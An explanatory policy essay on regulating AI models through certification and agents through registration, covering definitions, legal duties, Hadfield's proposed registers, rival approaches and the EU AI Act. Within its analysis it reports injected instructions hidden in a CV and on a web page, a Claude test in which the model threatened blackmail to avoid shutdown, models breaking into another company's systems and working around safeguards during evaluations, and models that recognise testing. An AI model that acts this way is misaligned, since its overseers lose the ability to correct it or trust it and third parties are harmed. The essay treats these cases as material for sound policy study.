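# Regulating AI models and AI agents separately: agent registration and model safety certification

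## Models, agents, and the two kinds of rule

An AI model is a trained neural network. An AI agent is software built around a model so that it can take actions, such as sending emails, paying refunds or booking flights. Different firms can build thousands of agents on the same model for unrelated jobs. Some regulators and scholars therefore propose two sets of rules. The first would have an authorised body test models and certify those that meet stated safety requirements. The second would put agents in an official register, so that someone who loses money through an agent's action could find out who is responsible.

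In everyday speech, people call both models and agents "the AI". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts published in February 2026, classes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content filters.

### From a model to an agent

An AI model consists of numbers called weights. Each weight sets the strength of a connection between simple processing units in a layered network. A language model turns a user's text into numbers, runs them through a vast series of additions and multiplications, and turns the result back into text. Training produces the model's rules by adjusting the weights whenever the output misses the target, so no programmer writes those rules.

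Training has two main stages. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, typically for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A language model learns to predict the next piece of text. The resulting model can continue almost any passage fluently, but it is a poor assistant. Post-training makes it more useful. Developers show the model further examples from the field they care about, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward can come from people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer.

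*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), credits that automatic kind of reward with much of the recent improvement in agents' ability to make multi-step plans and use tools. So some of an agent's skill at planning and using tools is already in the model's weights before anyone builds the agent.

The term "base model" is ambiguous. In machine learning it means a model fresh from pre-training, which has only learned to predict. In policy writing it often means any model that others build on, including one that has been post-trained. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it both ways within a few paragraphs, first for the product of pre-training and then for whatever a developer releases to the public. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a technical survey, uses the broader sense when it attributes an agent's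 reliability to the full stack of software "rather than the base model alone". A rule for "base models" could therefore cover either pre-trained models that few customers ever see or nearly every commercial model. "General-purpose model" is a safer term. It means a model that can do many different tasks, and it is also the EU AI Act's legal category for most large models.

On its own, a model only takes in text and produces text. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) calls it stateless, meaning that it keeps nothing from one use to the next. To get anything done in the world, it needs a scaffold, which is the surrounding software that supplies instructions, a memory, tools and a loop. In the loop, the software sends the model its instructions and the task, and the model produces text that names a next step, such as a request to look up order 4471. The software carries out the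 lookup, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again, repeating this process until the task is finished or something stops the loop. Reid and colleagues call the looping part the "harness" and keep "scaffold" for the rest, but "scaffold" is commonly used for both.

Reid and colleagues count a system as an agent only if it has the loop, however capable its model is. NIST, the US standards agency, uses a slightly different definition. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes a model plus scaffolding software whose tools allow "a range of discretionary actions", and it excludes chatbots that are not configured to act autonomously. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) needed a test they could apply to products on the market. They require, among other things, at least three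 tool calls without human help, a free choice of tools, and the ability to change things on a computer as well as read them. They also require versatility, so an agent that only handles refunds might fail their test but meet NIST's definition.

Despite these differences, the definitions share the idea that an agent is a model plus a scaffold, deployed to pursue a goal by taking actions with limited human supervision. This is close to the glossary entry in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. "Limited" is a matter of degree, so every legal definition will have to specify the degree with a number or an adjective.

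### One model, three agents

Suppose that Company M, the model provider, trains a general-purpose model and sells access to it. An agent provider builds an agent on the model and supplies it to a deployer, who uses it. The businesses and spending limits below are invented, but the tasks of the two business agents follow the catalogue of common agent types in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026).

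| | Refund agent | CV-screening agent | Shopping agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Company M | Company M | Company M |
| Agent provider | A customer-service software firm | The employer's own IT department | Company M |
| Deployer | An online shop | The employer | A private person |
| Tools | Order records, payment system, email | Applicant database, calendar, email | Web browser, stored payment card |
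| Permissions | Read any order; refund up to €100; pass larger claims to staff | Read and rank CVs; offer interview slots; draft rejections for a human to send | Visit any shop; spend up to €50; ask before spending more |

Company M appears in all three columns with the same model weights, but the other roles vary. The employer is both agent provider and deployer, and M supplies the whole product for the shopping agent. It is realistic for one company's model to underlie several agents. Staufer and colleagues examined 30 widely used agents at the end of 2025 and found that nearly all relied on three model families, GPT, Claude and Gemini.

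Permissions limit how an agent can use its tools, as the €100 ceiling does for the payment system. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, groups tools and permissions together as an agent's "action-space", the range of things it can do. The framework distinguishes this from autonomy, the degree to which the agent decides how to proceed without asking. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision and grades it by the user's role, which goes from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer as autonomy increases. The shopping agent's €50 limit makes its owner an approver of larger purchases. If she deletes the limit, she becomes an observer, even though the model and the tools stay the same.

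Each agent can also run as many copies at once. On a busy day the refund agent may have several hundred instances, each handling one customer with its own record of the conversation. Agents can also deal with each other. If the shopping agent returns a pair of boots, for example, it may deal with the shop's refund agent. Each is then the other's counterparty, the general term for anyone an agent deals with, whether a shop, a bank or a public office. Both agents run on Company M's weights, but they act for people with opposed interests.

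All three agents are "goal-directed" in the modest sense that their users state an outcome and the system chooses the intermediate steps. The shopping agent is told to buy waterproof boots in size 42 for under €50, but it isn't given a list of shops or an order in which to visit them. According to *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), the language model determines which actions to take, how many, and in what order while the task is running, and two runs of the same agent on the same task may take different paths. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, has proposed a test for a much stronger form of goal-direction, in which an agent is given $100,000 and told to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months.

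None of this implies that agents are conscious or want anything. Staufer and colleagues call words such as "pursue" and "choose" shorthand for computational processes. When Reid and colleagues write that an agent "plans", they mean that it produces outputs people would associate with planning if they came from a human.

### Registration, notification, certification, licensing

Four legal duties come up again and again in proposals for AI, and they ask quite different things of a company.

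*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) defines registration as a formal requirement that a person, company or product be known to a government agency in order to take part legally in a jurisdiction. The agency records who or what is registered but does not have to evaluate them. In 2023, Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a register of the most advanced models. Developers would confidentially disclose to the government the computing power and data used to build a model, the tests they had run and the risks they knew of. They would not have to meet any standard or run any particular test.

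Notification is a narrower duty, which requires telling the authority when a specified event happens. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which the Trump administration repealed in January 2025, relied largely on notification. Hadfield describes its demands on industry as minimal. Developers had to tell the government when they trained a model above a certain size and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to draw out harmful behaviour, but the order did not specify which tests to run.

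A model certificate would be a statement by an authorised body that a named version of a model met stated safety requirements under stated conditions. The evidence would come from capability tests, which measure what a model can do when it tries, such as breaking into a computer network, and propensity tests, which measure what it tends to do when it is free to choose. Capability results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out the model's full ability. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023) uses the related term "audit" for verification that a system complies with regulations, best practices or standards, before or after its release. A certificate can be voluntary, and customers or insurers may require one where the law does not.

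Under licensing, a developer must get an authority's permission before building or releasing a system, and often has to meet set criteria. China's 2024 draft security standard for licensing models, for example, required a model to answer a set share of questions from a standard question bank "correctly". The United States has moved away from licensing. According to a 2026 paper from Stanford University's Hoover Institution, the executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary arrangement for leading laboratories to share models with federal evaluators, and explicitly ruled out reading it as mandatory licensing or preclearance.

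In practice the categories overlap. Hadfield would require commercial buyers to check that a model is registered, and would let the government suspend a registration if serious risks emerged. Suspension would shut the model out of the commercial market, so she calls registration a potential "off-switch". A register with that power and with discretion over which models to admit would in effect be a licensing scheme. It helps to check whether such a proposal makes the company wait for approval and whether it requires any testing.

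Registration and certification can each apply to both models and agents. Hadfield wants registers of models, so that governments can see what companies are building, and of agents, so that courts can reach whoever is responsible. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes "autonomy certificates" for agents. Certification is usually paired with models and registration with agents because the two instruments do different jobs. A dangerous ability in a model's weights carries over to every agent built on them, so it makes sense to test the model. When an agent wrongly pays a refund, a particular deployer is behind it. An agent register would be an official list linking each agent's identifier to someone legally answerable for the agent. Counterparties would also need a way to tell a genuine identifier from a borrowed one, usually a credential, which is a digital and typically cryptographic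 proof of identity or of permission to act.

### The comparison with cars

In many countries, cars are subject to both kinds of rule. An authority must approve a design, or "type", before the maker may sell it, and that approval covers every car built to the design. Each car also gets its own number plate, which identifies its registered keeper. The plate helps to find a driver who jumped a red light, which type approval can't do, but it isn't evidence that the brakes work. In this analogy, the model corresponds to the approved design and each deployed agent to a car on the road.

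The car analogy fits the division of labour, but it fits less well the things being approved and numbered. A carmaker has to build each additional car, whereas a deployer can create a thousand more copies of the refund agent by changing a setting, and each copy may finish its work and vanish within seconds. Cars of one type also share defects, but Reid and colleagues point out that identical agents can repeat a single flaw at great speed and scale, faster than a human supervisor can step in. Models are also harder to recall, because some developers publish the weights for anyone to download and cannot then retrieve the copies.

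Software also changes after approval. Developers go on fine-tuning models that are already in use, and agent providers rewrite instructions and add tools. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes an agent at time t as a combination of θ_t, the model's weights, and Σ_t, the scaffold, which together determine its behaviour and can both change over time. A model certificate covers the weights only as they were when it was issued. Hadfield notes that someone who tests a company's model over the internet cannot easily tell whether the company altered it afterwards, or which model handled a given request.

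An agent has no obvious place to display a number plate. A car carries its plate on the bumper, where any bystander can read it, but an agent reaches a shop as a stream of requests over a network. Its model may run in one company's data centre and its scaffold and memory in another's. Any identifier the agent presents is itself data, so a fraudster can copy it as easily as they can copy the agent. It is also difficult to decide what counts as one agent.

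AI models are harder to test than cars. A regulator can buy a car, take it apart and crash it, and use public physics and engineering to explain the result. Hadfield observes that the most advanced models stay largely inside the companies that make them, and that no established science predicts how they will behave. A certified model is also closer to an approved engine than to an approved car. Type approval covers a car's brakes, lights and steering, but a model has nothing comparable until someone builds a scaffold around it. A careful firm and a careless one can each build their own agent on the same certified model.

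## Why regulate models and agents separately

The case for two sets of rules rests on four claims. Some hazards come from a model's weights and are present wherever the model runs, while others come from tools, permissions and instructions added later. Different parties control the weights and the additions. There are far fewer models than agents. Agents also change faster than models. If these claims are right, an authority can test each model once on everyone's behalf, and a much cheaper scheme can keep track of the agents and the people behind them. Each claim only partly fits the refund, CV-screening and shopping agents, and the exceptions affect how the rules should be written.

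### Where the hazards are

Suppose that Company M's model follows almost any instruction in the text it reads. A customer persuades the refund agent to refund a parcel that did arrive. An applicant hides a line in a CV telling any AI reader to rank it first, and the screening agent does so. Text on a web page leads the shopping agent to buy the wrong boots. The same weakness in the model causes all three losses, and neither the shop nor the employer can retrain the model to remove it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that fixing a model that repeats sensitive training data or produces prohibited content is more reliable than making every agent developer build overlapping safeguards.

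Faults in the weights can also show up in unexpected places. Hadfield cites an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a publicly available model on many examples of insecure computer code. The model then wrote insecure code, but it also advised people unhappy with their spouse to hire a hitman. A regulator of online shops or recruitment would have no reason to test for such advice.

Other hazards arise only when someone deploys the model. If the shop raises the refund agent's limit from €100 to €10,000, the agent can lose a hundred times as much on a claim, even though its weights haven't changed. The employer can also change a setting to let the screening agent send rejections itself. Testing the weights would not detect either change.

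Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine in the company's office. Claude lost money, partly by selling novelty metal cubes below cost. Months later, with improved models and a second agent acting as "CEO", the business did much better in that office. But when Anthropic deployed the same system at the *Wall Street Journal*, the system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. This is only one anecdote, but it suggests that good results in one office may not carry over to another.

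Most harms depend on both the model and the agent built on it. For example, a model that is easily tricked can't issue a refund without access to a payment system, and giving a sound model that access is much less risky. So it may be better to ask where someone can fix a hazard than where it came from. Some fixes should be made in the model's weights, because one repair there protects every agent that uses the model, while others should be left to the deployer, because only the deployer knows what the agent is for.

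### Who controls what

Company M can retrain the model but doesn't know the shop's refund ceiling, while the shop can quickly lower the ceiling but can't change the model's weights. Gardhouse and colleagues describe the same asymmetry in the EU's rules: model providers generally have more expertise and money, but downstream firms know the setting. They also warn against giving a duty to someone who lacks the practical control to carry it out, as American software companies have sometimes done by pushing risk management onto their users.

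The refund agent fits this premise best because it involves three separate businesses, while the CV-screening agent involves only two. The premise barely holds for the shopping agent, because the owner chooses little more than a spending limit and M controls the rest. Separate rules would require M to complete two sets of paperwork for one product. But a shop that receives a bad order would still need to know whose agent placed it, and it could not learn that from the model's certificate.

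The payment or booking tool an agent uses often comes from a separate company. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act treats such suppliers as neither model providers nor system providers. The Act leaves their part in managing the risk mainly to contracts. Combining model certification with agent registration would leave the same gap unless the rules explicitly covered tool suppliers.

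### Numbers and speed

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) estimate that five to ten American firms build the most advanced systems, with development costs in the hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. An authority could get to know that many firms well, but not every shop with a refund agent. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office had 125 staff in six units in late 2025, and that METR, a private organisation with the narrower job of testing mainly for the dangers of frontier models acting as agents, employed 30 people. Recording a name and an address takes far less skill than testing a model. One thorough examination of M's model would serve all three example agents, and each agent would then need only an entry in the register.

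Only frontier models are few in number. According to Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI*, China's best models are only months behind America's, and most are open-weight, so anyone can download and alter them. If every altered copy counts as a new model, the number of models begins to approach the number of agents.

Agents can change much faster than models. OpenAI released o3-mini a few months after o1, but a shop can change its agent's refund ceiling twice in an afternoon. If one approval covered both the model and the agent, each new ceiling would either trigger a new examination or leave the shop with an approval for a version it no longer used. With separate records, the agent's record can change without affecting the model's.

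This premise may not remain true. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) describes agents that work out a plan slowly, then fine-tune their own language model on the steps that succeeded so that they can skip the planning next time. If the employer's screening agent did this every night with the day's applications, its weights would change as often as its instructions.

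### Hadfield's two registers

Gillian Hadfield, of Johns Hopkins University, also arrives at separate schemes for models and agents, but her reasoning is different. She starts from the view that governments need to know about models and courts need to know about agents.

She takes the word "legibility" from James Scott, who used it for the knowledge a state must have of people and property before it can tax or govern them. China's Qin dynasty began imposing surnames in the fourth century BC for this reason. On her account, AI was legible enough until the end of 2022. When a bank used AI to score loan applications, for example, the regulator already knew the bank. General-purpose models made AI less legible, she argues, because their uses have no obvious limit and most knowledge about them stays inside the companies that build them. She compares them with electricity, which governments regulate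 both directly and through the appliances that run on it.

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposes a register of models at or slightly above the level of GPT-4, then the most capable model available. Developers' confidential disclosures would include each model's training methods and known capabilities, but developers would keep the weights and training files. In the United States, a secure office in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could run the register at first. Developers who gave poor or deceptive information would face substantial penalties, at minimum removal from the register, and nobody could lawfully deploy or use an unregistered model above the threshold.

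Hadfield explains that the threshold marks the point where the government stops knowing what exists, not where danger begins, so it should move as models improve. The 2023 proposal differed from the draft EU AI Act of the time, which would have put details of such models in a public database and imposed further requirements on them.

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 model, after reports that Amazon researchers had found a way round the model's safeguards. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone, and access returned nineteen days after the order. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy* blames the lack of any clear, public process for restricting a model. A register with a lawful power of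 suspension could supply one. But the department already had an agreement with Anthropic to test models before release, so the company's lack of legibility to the government can't have been the whole problem. The government also needed published grounds for acting on what it knew.

Hadfield's argument for registering agents is that a claimant has to know whom to sue and where to send the papers. Companies solve this by registering, since the public record names someone who will accept legal documents and claimants don't have to find the shareholders. In mid-2025, agents such as OpenAI's Operator still made the user enter a name and card details for each purchase, so the shop knew its customer. Developers want agents that can work for days without the user. Such an agent might hire a warehouse or sign a supply contract, and the other party might never learn who had sent it.

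Lawmakers would still have to decide who is liable for harm an agent causes. They could choose the user or the model's developer, and the register would record their choice. Hadfield thinks there is a reasonable chance that lawmakers will eventually let some agents own property and be sued in their own names, as companies can. Such an agent would need assets or insurance as well as an entry in the register, or someone who won a claim against it would collect nothing.

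The model register would be confidential because it would hold trade secrets, while the agent register would have to be public so that a shop or a supplier could consult it. This is a practical reason to keep them separate, even when one company supplies both the model and the agent. Hadfield's argument offers less support for model certification, since her model register requires no tests. She sees that register as a base for later rules, including a market of licensed private regulators.

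### Regulate the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, propose regulating the large businesses that develop frontier AI. A statute might, for example, apply to any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It would cover the company's conduct as a whole, including its security, staff vetting and the models it uses internally.

It is difficult to define which models a law should cover. California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Shortly after the veto, OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by doing more computation each time someone asked a question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding but would almost certainly have fallen below that threshold. Counting the operations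 is also difficult, because it is unclear whether to include failed training runs or the computing used to produce artificial training data. A law could instead cover models that show dangerous behaviour, but that would give developers a reason not to look for it.

Some risks don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a training method. A developer might own a powerful agent that lacks knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model that has it, and the risk would come from using them together. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI companies are more like banks than drug companies, because a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product risky, whereas a drug company's later actions don't usually make a pill it has already sold more dangerous.

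This is a good argument about frontier developers, but it has little to do with refund agents, because the customer-service software firm in the example will never spend $1 billion a year on research. Gardhouse and colleagues make the same complaint about recent laws in California and New York that apply based on the developer's size, since small firms can also build capable agents. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, accept that laws for a few frontier companies may be necessary now but call them "wholly incomplete" for the wider problems of the market.

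Ball and Ramakrishnan limit their proposal to frontier risks and allow that some duties within it might concern the properties of models. An authority could therefore use a spending threshold to decide whose models to examine. This would replace the computing threshold, the weakest part of many model rules, without changing the case for an agent register.

### Regulate only the use

The best-known alternative is the title of an *IEEE Spectrum* article, *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison (2024) quotes, compares the creator of a model to the developer of a web browser or a calculator, who can't guarantee that nobody will do harm with it. He argues that if the law made creators liable, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could afford to build such tools. He would regulate high-risk applications in fields such as healthcare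 and criminal justice.

Engler (2022), in *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*, adds that designing a general-purpose model well can't settle whether a particular application should exist. M's model might pass every test, and it would still be an open question whether employers should let software rank job applicants. Engler would put all the legal responsibility on the business that applies the model. In exchange, a developer who wanted to sell into high-risk fields would have to hand over the model itself, so that the business could take it apart and test it. Employers could then inspect the model they are responsible for, but few have staff who know how.

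Even expert users may miss important problems in a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a tendency to deceive, if a model has one, will have entered its weights during training, and that users have little ability to detect it. They also point out that it would be odd to impose a rule about AI systems blackmailing their users on the users themselves. In testimony to Canada's parliament, recorded on openparliament.ca, a witness said that some risks come irreducibly from the model and that nobody can count the uses of a tool like ChatGPT. He called regulating those uses one by one a losing game of whac-a-mole.

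Rules on use can also reach very far. Ball had warned of this in *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, and a Texas bill, HB 1709, later provided an example. The bill, which legislators considered until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system whose decisions could materially affect a person's access to jobs, banking, insurance and much else. On Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading, a firm that posted a job advertisement on social media might have had to file both, because an algorithm decides who sees the post. A court might have read the bill more sensibly. Still, some people prefer use-based rules because they seem light, and this draft suggests they may not be.

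The CV-screening agent needs rules about its use however models are regulated, because employers are responsible for discrimination in hiring with or without AI. But regulating only use leaves some harms unaddressed. Engler concedes that his own plan does nothing about what he calls proliferation harms, such as fake pornography and disinformation, which people produce outside any regulated trade. He doubts that rules on models can prevent these harms either.

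### Limit how long agents act alone

Takayuki Osogami, of IBM Research, would regulate AI agents by how far they can act without a human, regardless of how developers build them. He is concerned with catastrophes on the scale of human extinction. He argues that any single action is harmless, because developers can recognise harmful actions and exclude them, and that a few actions together are not much worse. But nobody can be sure that a chain of thousands or millions of actions is safe when a machine has optimised it towards a goal.

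In its simplest form, his rule lengthens the chain of actions an agent may take by one action at a time. If experience has shown that every chain of up to T − 1 actions carries very low risk, then a chain of T actions should carry low risk, since it is only one step longer, and a regulator may let the agent take T actions in a row. Good experience with T would presumably justify T + 1. The regulator doesn't need to know the state of the world in which the agent acts, only what actions it took, and the agent's software can record those.

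The rule also avoids several problems with counting computation. Osogami considers the computation an agent uses while working, as well as the training total that o1 made unreliable. Researchers know much less about how danger grows with computation during work. It is hard to say where a session ends, because an agent can store results from one session and use them in another. Many agents can also work on one problem in parallel, which raises the chance that one of them finds a harmful shortcut.

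But a limit on steps also fails when many instances run in parallel. Each of the shop's several hundred refund instances settles its claim in a handful of actions. None would come near a limit of a thousand, and a fraudster who found a phrase that triggers a refund could collect €100 from every one. The software firm can't exclude the harmful action in advance either, because paying €100 is wrong only when the parcel isn't missing. Osogami is thinking of much larger dangers, where long chains of actions probably do matter more. Even there, his rule relies on past good behaviour, and he warns elsewhere in the paper that an agent might behave well until a chosen date.

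His proposed limit on steps could be a condition attached to agents, alongside spending limits. Someone would have to count the steps and know which agent took them and who was answerable if it exceeded the limit.

### Forbid the most capable planners

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) argues that no certificate should be available for agents that plan over long periods far better than people can. Suppose developers give such an agent the objective of maximising its reward, and humans control the reward and may withhold it. A good enough planner will find that it can secure more reward by removing the humans' control, if it gets the chance. Cohen and colleagues believe that long-term planning agents in general have this incentive, not only those trained by reward. They propose forbidding developers to build sufficiently capable ones and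 controlling the resources needed to build them.

A ban would be excessive if tests could separate safe planners from dangerous ones, but *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, explains why this is difficult. To find out whether a system would escape human control, testers have to give it an opportunity to escape. A real opportunity makes the test dangerous, but a capable system may notice a fake one and behave itself. Gardhouse and colleagues cite 2025 research which found that language models can often tell when someone is evaluating them.

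Testing AI models has already harmed an outside company. Homeland Security Newswire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during internal cybersecurity evaluations. The models communicated through unauthorised channels and worked around their developers' safeguards. The evaluation did reveal this behaviour, which counts against the worry that tests will miss it. But those models were presumably much less capable than the planners that Cohen and colleagues fear, so the incident doesn't show that tests would still work on such planners.

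One practical weakness of the ban is that, if tests can't identify the dangerous systems, a regulator needs another way to decide which ones are "sufficiently capable". Osogami notes that the article's only specific criterion is training compute, which he also criticizes. The think tank CFG would prohibit long-term planning agents only "until proven safe". If Cohen and colleagues are right about testing, tests can't provide that proof, and the prohibition would last until someone found another kind.

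Hadfield co-wrote the *Science* article and has also proposed registers. The two proposals are compatible because the ban would set an upper limit on what an authority may certify, and models and agents below that limit would still need rules. These include systems far below it, such as one that settles refund claims.

### Goal-directed behaviour in the weights

Reward-based training teaches models to plan and use tools, which casts doubt on the distinction drawn so far between the model as the source of abilities and the scaffold as what makes it act. Ball and Ramakrishnan recall that experts once expected about 99 per cent of a model's training computation to go into learning to predict text. By mid-2025, industry observers estimated that later stages, which include reward-based training, took up 10 to 20 per cent, and many expected that share to grow. These estimates come from outsiders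 and are more than a year old, but the upward trend is not in dispute. If training gives a model the habit of pursuing goals through tools, much of what a regulator might call "the agent" is already in the model's weights.

Gardhouse and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment that shows how the parts combine. Researchers gave Claude access to a simulated company's email and a broad goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. The emails revealed that the company's leaders planned to shut Claude down, and also contained unrelated personal information. Claude threatened to disclose this information unless the leaders cancelled the shutdown. The researchers had supplied the inbox and the goal, but the model resorted to blackmail without being instructed to.

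A regulator could easily miss behaviour like this by separating models from agents too strictly. If the model's examiners only ask it single questions and leave anything "agentic" to the agent scheme, they will never see the threat. The register won't reveal it either, since registration involves no testing. The examiners have to give the model tools, a task and time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already asks providers to test their riskiest models in this way. The results apply to the model in the scaffold the examiners used, and another scaffold may bring out different behaviour. Ball and Ramakrishnan go further, saying that there is no such thing as a safe model in itself, because safety depends on the systems and processes around it.

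The division between passive models and active agents therefore doesn't hold, but models and agents still differ in what training and deployment each provide. Training can make a model very good at operating payment systems, but it can't give the model access to this shop's payment system or permission to spend €100 of the shop's money, which the deployer grants. The weights also don't record which of the hundreds of shops that may use the same model sent the agent that paid a fraudulent claim. An agent register would hold that information. The need for it won't shrink as models become more capable of acting alone, and if anything will grow, because people will leave them alone for longer.

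If Company M spent a fifth of its training budget teaching the model to finish tasks, it also can't excuse itself by saying that it sold a harmless text predictor and the software firm turned it into an agent. M may have trained the shopping agent's model with the same tools it ships. Testing the weights without those tools would then be rather artificial, and an authority might do better to examine the finished product.

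### The criticism of rules about artefacts

Gardhouse and colleagues object to attaching rules to discrete artefacts, which both model certification and agent registration would do. The EU AI Act, they argue, takes this approach by attaching its duties to models or systems, on the assumption that each has identifiable risks and a responsible party. But an agent's risks depend on its surroundings, tools and permissions, and they can rise sharply when someone connects a new tool, even if the agent's legal classification stays the same.

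In the boots example, the shopping agent could return the boots to a shop whose own refund agent handles the claim. Even with M's model certified and both agents registered, the two agents could fall into a loop in which one keeps asking for a refund and the other keeps granting it, though neither is faulty on its own. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a "many-hands problem", in which several parties each hold part of the knowledge and control and none sees the whole risk. They add that when agents deal with each other, no single company can collect the necessary information.

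Others make similar criticisms. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends that regulators cover the whole chain of risk in a given use. In Homeland Security Newswire, a legal scholar proposes starting from the interests that need protection, such as privacy and safety, and working out duties for everyone whose conduct affects them. A commentary in Fortune (2026) questions whether anyone can certify what a system will do with a tool that did not exist when the system was tested. It recommends continuous evaluation of systems in real use, modelled on the rules for drivers and doctors.

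All this is a strong argument against a certificate meant to show how agents will behave in the world. It is a weaker argument against a certificate of something narrower, such as that testers tried hard to get a named model to help with a cyberattack and failed. It hardly weakens the case for the register, which is meant to identify who is behind an agent after it has caused harm. Gardhouse and colleagues want lawmakers to look beyond the artefact, to the contract, tort and financial law that already governs the places where agents work. A shop that wants to use any of that law over the boots must first find out who sent the other agent. Continuous evaluation also depends on this kind of information, because an inspector can't follow an agent in real use without knowing that it is running and who is running it.

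## How current law divides models from agents

The EU AI Act is the closest thing in force to two separate schemes, because it sets some duties for models and others for the systems that firms build with them. Its scope clause, as it stands in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), names providers of "AI systems" and of "general-purpose AI models" separately. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. Gardhouse and colleagues note that lawmakers added the rules on general-purpose models later in the negotiations.

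### Duties on models in the EU

The Act's duties on models apply only to general-purpose models. Generality is hard to measure, so the Commission's guidelines rely mainly on the amount of computation used in training. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the indicative threshold is 10^23 FLOP for a model that can generate language, images or audio. A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers.

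Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, give firms that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the documentation requirements, unless the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks that come with the most capable models.

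The Act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. Suppose that Company M's model has 400 billion weights and that M trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per weight per token, so the total is about

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

M must therefore notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. M can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk despite the computation used to train it, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and it must publish a list of all models with systemic risk.

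Once its model is in the class, M has to evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. M does the testing itself, guided by a voluntary code of practice. The process doesn't lead to a certificate, and no authority has to approve the model before M sells it. The Commission's AI Office can demand information, run its own evaluations and impose fines, but according to Mayer Brown, the power to enforce these duties starts only on 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

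### Duties on systems in the EU

An "AI system" under the Act is a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Most duties on systems apply only to high-risk ones. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because its provider intends it for one of eight sensitive areas, including employment, education and law enforcement.

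The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, check its data, keep logs, design it so that people can oversee it, and show that it meets the Act's requirements. In most of the eight areas, the provider assesses compliance itself. It then enters its name and contact details in an EU database, along with the system's name, purpose and the countries where it is available. Most of the database is public.

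Deployers have to register only if they are public authorities or act on behalf of one. If a vendor sells one CV-screening system to 500 private employers, the database will therefore contain one entry for the product, in the vendor's name, and none for the employers. This matters little to a rejected applicant, who knows where she applied, but it would matter much more to a shop that received an order from an unknown agent and needed to find out who was using it.

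### No category for agents

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that agents are "not a separate category of AI". It comes from the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's public helpdesk for firms that have to apply the Act. A typical agent contains at least one general-purpose model and also counts as an AI system, since it usually has an interface, so the rules for models and the rules for systems both apply. The Commission qualifies this with "typically" because people use the word "agent" for different kinds of thing, and it calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

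Nannini and colleagues explain that an agent built on another company's model creates two regulated objects, the model and the system. The model provider is responsible for the first and the agent provider for the second. They say lawmakers deliberately left out an agent category, defining AI systems by what they do so that they wouldn't have to amend the law for each new design.

The drawback is that an agent's duties depend mostly on its field of use and very little on how freely it acts. An agent that answers questions about refunds falls into the same class as one that pays refunds.

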